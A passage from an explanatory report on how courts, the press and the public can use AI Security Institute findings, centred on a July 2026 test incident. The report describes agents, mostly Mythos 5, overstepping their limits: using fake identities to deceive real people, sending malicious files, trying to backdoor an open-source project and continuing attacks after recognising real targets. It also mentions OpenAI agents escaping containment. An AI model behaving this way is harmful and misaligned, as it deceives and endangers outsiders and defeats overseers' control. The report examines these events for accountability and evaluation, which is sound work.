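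The Court of Appeal agreed in 2014. Sheehan (2014), a barrister who represented the Transport Secretary in the appeal, explained the new basis for the old rule in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence*. A fair trial requires the appointed judge to decide the case, and the judge should not adopt the conclusions of someone who is neither the judge nor an expert. If a report also contains opinions that needed no expertise, the judge should normally read the whole document and ignore those parts rather than spend time removing them.

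These decisions could have a strange effect if ministers asked a judge to investigate the July incident. An English civil court might have to disregard her conclusions, while it could consider those of AISI's engineers. After the bank BCCI collapsed, Lord Bingham, a senior British judge, led an inquiry into how the Bank of England had supervised it. The House of Lords later held that his findings would be inadmissible at the trial of a claim against the Bank, because he had acted in a judicial role.

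The rules for expert witnesses would not keep AISI's report out either. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party needs the court's permission to call an expert, whose first duty is to the court. But the Court of Appeal held that Part 35 covers only experts instructed for the proceedings, and AISI did not write its report for a lawsuit. This matters most to claimants with little money, because a judge may refuse permission for costly experts in a small case, while the claimant could still use the published report. AISI's staff would also probably count as experts, since the court thought the bar was not "particularly high".

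AISI's report would still deserve less weight than the one in *Rogers*. Leggatt stressed that the air investigators were entirely independent of the parties and had long experience of crashes. They also had to give anyone whose reputation might suffer a chance to comment on a draft. AISI is independent of Anthropic and of any person its agents targeted, but it ran the test that went wrong. It had never seen an agent target people before, and no law requires it to consult a developer before publishing.

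The Tiger Moth investigators tested whether the passenger's camera could have jammed the controls by putting someone of similar build in the seat, with a similar jacket and camera. Leggatt gave their account of the test as an example of a statement that mixed fact and opinion, and admitted it with the rest of the report. AISI's later reconstruction of the July attack was also an experiment to test a possible cause, so an English judge could probably consider it on the same basis.

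### Why American law keeps some crash reports out

In the United States, no part of a National Transportation Safety Board report on an accident may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)). *Rainey* could allow an accident report into evidence only because the report came from the Navy.

The bar has three main justifications. Jurors might adopt the view of a respected public body without weighing the evidence. Investigators would also spend their time in lawsuits, and parties would press them to word findings in one side's favor. Finally, airlines and manufacturers help the Board establish the facts, and they might be less frank if its report could make them lose a trial.

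Under the National Transportation Safety Board's regulations, the bar on using its reports in court covers only the final report, which includes the probable cause. Litigants can use the factual reports that the Board's investigators write, and they can question investigators about what they saw but not about their opinions. Each side then hires its own experts to work out the cause from the same facts.

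The British government and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, similarly argued in *Rogers* that admitting the report would harm future investigations, according to HFW (2014), a law firm whose lawyers acted for the Association in the appeal. The court was not persuaded that co-operation would fall much. The difference between the two countries has something to do with juries. English judges decide nearly all civil cases alone, and Leggatt thought judges could be trusted to evaluate evidence rationally.

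Under English law, if marine accident inspectors used their legal powers to enter premises or board a ship, the parts of their report that draw on what they learned that way are inadmissible in cases about blame, unless the court decides otherwise.

The concern about co-operation is stronger for AISI than for air investigators. Clarke (2014) pointed out in *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* that the British investigators hardly ever need their powers of compulsion, because people co-operate. But those powers exist, so an airline would gain little by becoming less helpful. If a developer cut AISI's access after a damaging court case, AISI would have no power to compel it to co-operate.

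This is a reasonable argument for limiting the use of AISI's findings in court, but copying the American bar would be unfair to claimants. People who sue after an air crash can give their experts a detailed factual record. Someone targeted by an AI agent would have only the published report, because AISI and the developer hold the transcripts. Barring AISI's conclusions would be much easier to defend if AISI also had to release the underlying facts to people with a genuine claim.

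### A worked claim against Anthropic

A fictional freelance programmer in Colorado receives a file that the Mythos 5 agent sent under a false name, and runs it on her work computer. She loses $120,000 in repairs and cancelled contracts and sues Anthropic for negligence in a US federal court. The table compares how that court and an English one would probably treat the main statements in AISI's report.

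| Statement by AISI | American federal court | English court | Who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents sent files and messages to persuade real people to run malicious code | Probably admissible as a finding | Admissible as fact | The claimant |
| 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5 | Probably admissible | Admissible | The claimant |
| Nobody told the agent to deceive; deception was a by-product of pursuing the task | Probably admissible if trustworthy | Admissible as expert opinion | Both sides |
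| AISI left internet access open and gave some agents faulty prompts | Probably admissible | Admissible | Anthropic |
| AISI did not expect behaviour of this severity | Probably admissible | Admissible | Anthropic |
| AISI found no resulting real-world harm | Probably admissible | Admissible | Anthropic |
| The incident "warrants immediate attention" | Probably irrelevant | The judge would ignore it | Neither |

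The claimant must first show that the agent targeted her. The statement about files and messages is good evidence that such messages went out, but the public account doesn't name the recipients. She would need her own copy of the message and the file, and an examination of her computer. AISI and GitHub sensibly removed what the agent had left behind, so she can't simply print the web pages. However, they also notified the users the model had interacted with, and a copy of that notice would help her a great deal. Otherwise she could require GitHub to produce its records of the accounts.

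Attributing the message to Mythos 5 should be easier, because AISI chose which model ran in each attempt. Anthropic might still question whether the agent that contacted her was running Mythos 5, since two of the 19 actions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcript of the run would settle this. A qualified person can certify in writing that a computer record is genuine, but that doesn't prove its contents are accurate, so the claimant would also want a witness to explain how AISI stored its logs and why the agent could not have changed them.

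The explanation that deception arose while the agent pursued its task would help the claimant argue that the model itself had a dangerous tendency. But Anthropic would answer that AISI had described several other causes at the same time and had not finished its analysis. The claimant's expert could also cite AISI's October study, in which Mythos 5 kept attacking despite strong evidence that its target was a real person. Anthropic would object that every run began in the middle of an attack, and that an explicit order usually stopped the model. An American court would probably also require the simulated situation to be substantially similar to the real one. The claimant could probably show that it was, since AISI built the simulation from the real transcript.

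A finding about the model's tendencies doesn't prove negligence. The claimant must also show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen this sort of harm and done more to prevent it. AISI's admission that it did not anticipate the behaviour is Anthropic's best evidence. Anthropic could argue that it had no reason to expect an attack that surprised government specialists in testing these models.

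The answer depends on what Anthropic knew before 25 July. Its own four incidents had happened by then, but it disclosed three only at the end of the month and found the fourth in August. If internal messages showed that staff had seen Mythos 5 attack outsiders in training or testing, AISI's surprise would matter much less. The claimant could demand such documents from Anthropic before trial, though the judge would probably restrict who could read them. AISI can't provide this evidence because it doesn't know how Anthropic trained the model.

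AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, describes the targets as "in practice, real people and organisations". Whether Mythos 5 understood that they were real would matter less in this lawsuit than it does to researchers, because negligence depends on what the developer should have foreseen. The claimant doesn't have to prove what the model believed.

Anthropic's defence would centre on the test conditions. Anthropic would point out that its classifiers were off, that AISI had given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid manipulating people, and that AISI had described these versions as not commercially available. The claimant could reply that Anthropic had agreed to supply a model without classifiers for this kind of test, and that a careful developer might have asked how AISI would contain it. To make that argument she would need the testing agreement and the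 messages between the two organisations, neither of which is in the published report.

AISI's admissions could also reduce what she recovers, because Colorado law lets a jury assign a share of the blame to someone who isn't part of the case, and a defendant pays only its own share. If the jury put 60% of the blame on AISI and 40% on Anthropic, Anthropic would owe her $48,000 of the $120,000. She could try to sue AISI for the rest, but foreign governments have broad immunity in American courts. In England, Anthropic would normally owe her the full amount and could then claim a contribution from the government department responsible for AISI, so the admissions would mostly affect how Anthropic and the British government divided the bill.

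Anthropic would also use the statement that AISI had found no harm. The statement would be weak evidence against a claimant with repair invoices, because AISI could only report losses it knew about. But it would make a jury wonder why she had not come forward sooner. She would also need an independent examination of her computer to show that the agent's file had caused the damage.

Some of her strongest evidence might come from Anthropic. A party's own statements are not hearsay in an American court when the other side uses them against it. On 31 August Anthropic blamed recent incidents partly on a model's willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The statement was mainly about other incidents, but it supports her case even without evidence from AISI. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers would be less useful, because a claimant in a federal court can't use a defendant's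 later safety improvements to prove negligence.

Finally, she would want testimony from the AISI staff who ran the test and read the transcripts. They could explain how they had classified each action, and Anthropic could cross-examine them about the faulty prompts. An English court can summon such witnesses, though the government may object that their evidence would damage the public interest. An American court would have great difficulty getting their testimony. English courts can help collect evidence for foreign trials under a 1975 Act, but the Act does not allow orders against the Crown or against civil servants in their official capacity, so AISI's staff would have to agree to take part.

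A claimant relying on CAISI would face a similar obstacle. In *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court accepted that a federal employee could refuse to hand over records when his department's rules forbade it, and the Commerce Department's rules require its staff to get permission before testifying. Federal judges can review a refusal, but that takes time. Without AISI's staff, the Colorado programmer would have to rely on a published report that nobody from AISI had defended in court, and Anthropic's lawyers would point this out to the jury.

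## What the public can check

Journalists, businesses and ordinary citizens can't summon AISI's staff as witnesses or demand a developer's files. They have to work from what evaluators publish, and most people read only someone else's summary of it.

### How the press reported the July incident

AISI's blog post on the July 2026 incident, in which agents under test tried to deceive strangers, included two facts that limit what the incident shows. No agent escaped from its sandbox, because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. AISI also tested the models with the developers' hacking filters off, and nobody could buy them in those configurations. This second limit concerns only the missing filters, since Anthropic does sell Mythos 5 as a restricted model for cybersecurity work.

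The technology site The Next Web ran two stories covering the AISI incident on 5 August. The headline of the morning story, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), made the misconduct sound contained, although the agents had contacted real people on the public internet. Eight hours later, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) introduced the same incident as agents "breaking out of safety tests". OpenAI's agents did that before they attacked Hugging Face, but the agents at AISI did not.

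Other outlets differed in how much of AISI's caution they passed on. Two of the six compared below had restrained headlines. These were Muncaster's (2026) *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* and Gökmen's (2026) *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing*, written for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The other four headlines were *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026), *AI agents went rogue again* (Scientific American), *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Engadget) and *OpenAI, Anthropic model implicated in new security breaches during tests* (Reuters).

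| Report | Did it explain that no agent escaped? | Did it explain that the public gets the models with filters on? |
|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific American | Yes | Only through OpenAI's comment that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use |
| Engadget | In effect | No, but it mentioned disabled safeguards |
| Muncaster | In effect, after a comparison with sandbox breakouts | No, but it mentioned disabled filters |
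| Gökmen | Yes, but as a claim by Anthropic | No, but it mentioned reduced safeguards |
| Reuters | Yes, in the last paragraph | No, and it did not mention that the filters were off |

Reuters's omissions probably mattered most, because other newspapers reprint its stories. The Jerusalem Post's *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests* carried a later version of the Reuters story, in which Anthropic confirmed that its agent had created the fake identities, but the explanation about the sandbox still came last. Both versions quoted an outside researcher who thought Mythos 5 had acted "with apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person", without mentioning that AISI had called its own evidence on that question mixed.

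iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) had room in its one-line sub-headline to mention that the model was "without safety filters".

Some errors made the incident sound milder. AISI had said only that it found no evidence of real-world harm, but The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reported that the incident caused no actual harm. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) said the open internet access and disabled filters made the exercise "unusual", although AISI had described them as standard in its cyber testing. If the set-up was standard, readers should also want to know about AISI's earlier tests.

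Several outlets wrote that the agents had gone "rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the word can hide the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her criticism of the test's design is fair, but AISI had only asked the agents to hack a simulated network, and they also invented a reviewer and deceived a volunteer programmer. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, stressed that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* focused on the evaluator. "Lost control" is harsh, but it is more accurate than "escaped", since the agents acted for about three days before AISI noticed.

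Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, complained in the same Scientific American article that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, tests of Anthropic's and Meta's models had gone online by accident, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Stronger sandboxes would help with the first, but AISI's agents needed tighter limits on whom they could reach. Martin thought monitoring was lacking in all the cases.

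Journalists had few ways to resolve such questions. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests, and the government did not make its staff available. Reporters could still read the 35-page technical report, which includes details missing from the blog post. The Hacker News found in the report that AISI had planned since April to restrict agents to approved websites, but had postponed the work to build harder ranges. In the post, AISI admitted only that it had been too slow to reconsider open access.

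### What "tested by AISI" means

Developers mention government tests in their system cards. "Tested by AISI" means only that AISI ran some tests on some version of the model, though a buyer could easily take it as a seal of approval. AISI can't pass or fail a model, and a developer can release one after an unfavourable result. According to the peer who raised the matter in the House of Lords, Anthropic did this with Fable 5.

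Press coverage encourages the mistaken belief that AISI can ban models. Shivam, Dunton (2026) in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* all called AISI a "watchdog", a word Britons often use for regulators. Someone who believes this might conclude that any model still on sale must have satisfied AISI.

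NIST disclaims this sort of authority for the evaluation platform it launched in July 2026. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that it does not "approve, recommend, or endorse" any proprietary product, and that nobody should present its reports as endorsements. A developer could truthfully advertise its score on the platform, but not call its model NIST-approved. A buyer who sees either body's name in a system card should ask what the developer changed in the model after the test.

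Developers' and evaluators' accounts of the same test can also conflict. Reuters paraphrased OpenAI as saying that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unapproved actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. But Pinsent Masons quotes AISI as admitting in its technical report that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

Both organizations gave accounts that reflect badly on themselves. In OpenAI's, its model disobeyed instructions, and in AISI's, its instructions were inadequate. One possible explanation is that the prompt limited the agents to certain targets, which OpenAI read as forbidding everything else, while AISI meant that it had given no separate rule about the internet. The prompts may also have differed between runs. Outsiders can't settle this without the prompt from Sol's run, so for now the incident isn't clear proof that Sol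 broke an explicit order.

Press summaries add further uncertainty. Gökmen paraphrases OpenAI as saying that its model left the test environment, which would contradict AISI's statement that no agent broke out. When paraphrases conflict like this, readers can check the company's own post.

Anthropic's account differs from AISI's mainly in emphasis. In a post on X, which Engadget reproduced, Anthropic said the models' "normal safeguards were removed", while AISI wrote that it had disabled "some safety filters". The model's safety training was still in place and had failed, but a reader of Anthropic's post might think that nothing remained to restrain the model.

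### What outsiders can repeat

The easiest check is to calculate the uncertainty in a success rate or test whether the difference between two models could be due to chance. AISI publishes its run counts, so anyone can do this in a spreadsheet without running an AI model.

AISI also gives away much of its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a framework for testing language models, and later added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. It has since released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. With these tools and an account with a developer, a university laboratory can run a published test on a released model and look for faults in the scoring. It shouldn't expect exactly the same score, because results vary from run to run.

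Outsiders can use the shared software to inspect AISI's general methods, but they cannot confirm its most prominent cyber results because they still lack its private tasks and simulated networks.

The July incident is hard to check for a different reason. As The Hacker News pointed out, AISI's technical report gives no account names, repository names, web domains or file hashes. People could use hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files, to search their own computers for the agent's malicious code. AISI had a good reason to protect the identities of the people its agents targeted, but hashes would not have identified them. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users involved, but that gives everyone else no way to check.

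AISI's tests don't measure how a model behaves with its filters on, under a company's own instructions and with the company's own data, but a business can test this itself. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to build such tests. NIST invited comments from people who run the tests and people who use evaluation reports, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists.

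In the meantime, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly advised companies that the incident was "not evidence of ordinary production deployment" but was instructive about where autonomous agents may be heading.

### Why evaluators keep questions secret

Keeping test questions secret stops models from learning the answers in training, but it also stops outsiders from checking the test. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, shows this trade-off. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them.

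Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Secrecy helps keep memorised answers from distorting the ranking. If a model can answer a share *t* of the questions without memorisation and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*, its expected score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*t*. An average DualChem model, with *t* at 50%, would need to memorise only about 34% of the answers, or 204 questions, to match the best model's 67%. The published ranking would then reflect the training data more than skill in chemistry.

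But secrecy also leaves outsiders dependent on Scale, which helped write the questions, tested the models and supplied the figures. Scale sells testing services, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it could build similar benchmarks in any other field the government wanted. The results may still be right, but Scale's commercial interest is a reason for someone else to check them. Outsiders might also dispute what the score means, because a model that answers chemistry questions accurately may not be much help to a novice, who would still have to carry out the work in a laboratory.

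In NIST's new platform, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), an organisation with suitable data supplies a secret test, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs and scores them. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with measures of uncertainty. The data owner, the developer and the scorer can all be separate, so the public doesn't have to trust any single company with the whole process, though it must still trust NIST's scoring.

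NIST's new AI evaluation platform can't yet provide much evidence about dangerous AI. Its first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described it as focused on safety analysis. It opened with results from a single model. NIST cautions that a model's score on these tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

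Evaluators can publish a sample of their test questions and keep the rest private. On a 600-question chemistry test, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is about 4.0 percentage points. If the evaluator published 60 questions chosen at random and scored future models on the other 540, the margin would grow only to about 4.2 points. Chemists could then judge whether the published questions were sensible and correctly marked. They could check the scores only roughly, because 60 questions give a margin of about 13 points. The evaluator would also have to hold back any question that was itself dangerous.

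An evaluator could also publish a hash of the whole test before using it. When it retired the test and released the questions, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions had not changed. This would catch an evaluator that swapped questions to favour a model, though only years later.

### Reading one finding

Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), published on 28 October, covered AISI's October study of Mythos 5 under a headline that continued "Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People". The abstract by Järviniemi and colleagues makes clear that the study used simulated replications of the July test, which put no real person at risk, though a reader of the headline alone might think the model had attacked real programmers. The warnings came from the model, not from an AISI alarm. When researchers asked it directly, it said that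 the attack would harm real people.

The four questions that apply to any evaluator's finding help to establish what is left of the claim.

The public can check what access the evaluator had. AISI had its own record of the real attack and could run Mythos 5 repeatedly. But The Hacker News reported that AISI's July analysis relied on summaries of the model's reasoning, and AISI doesn't know how Anthropic trained the model. The study is therefore better evidence of what the model does than of why it does it.

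**How did the evaluator run the test?** AISI ran each set-up only 25 times, but Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs without an order to stop and in 3 of the 25 with one, a difference far too large to be chance. Every run began in the middle of an attack, so these figures don't show how often Mythos 5 would start one.

AISI ran the July test, so it has an interest in readers blaming the model. But the finding that a direct order usually worked is more credible because it reflects badly on AISI, which had not given its agents such an order in July.

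Outsiders would need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the study, and METR's planned review had apparently not come out by December. Anthropic found similar behaviour in experiments on a separate incident, which gives the study some support, but Anthropic isn't independent either.

A journalist could therefore safely write that, in AISI's simulations of the July attack, Mythos 5 kept going despite strong evidence that its target was a real person, and that an explicit order usually stopped it.
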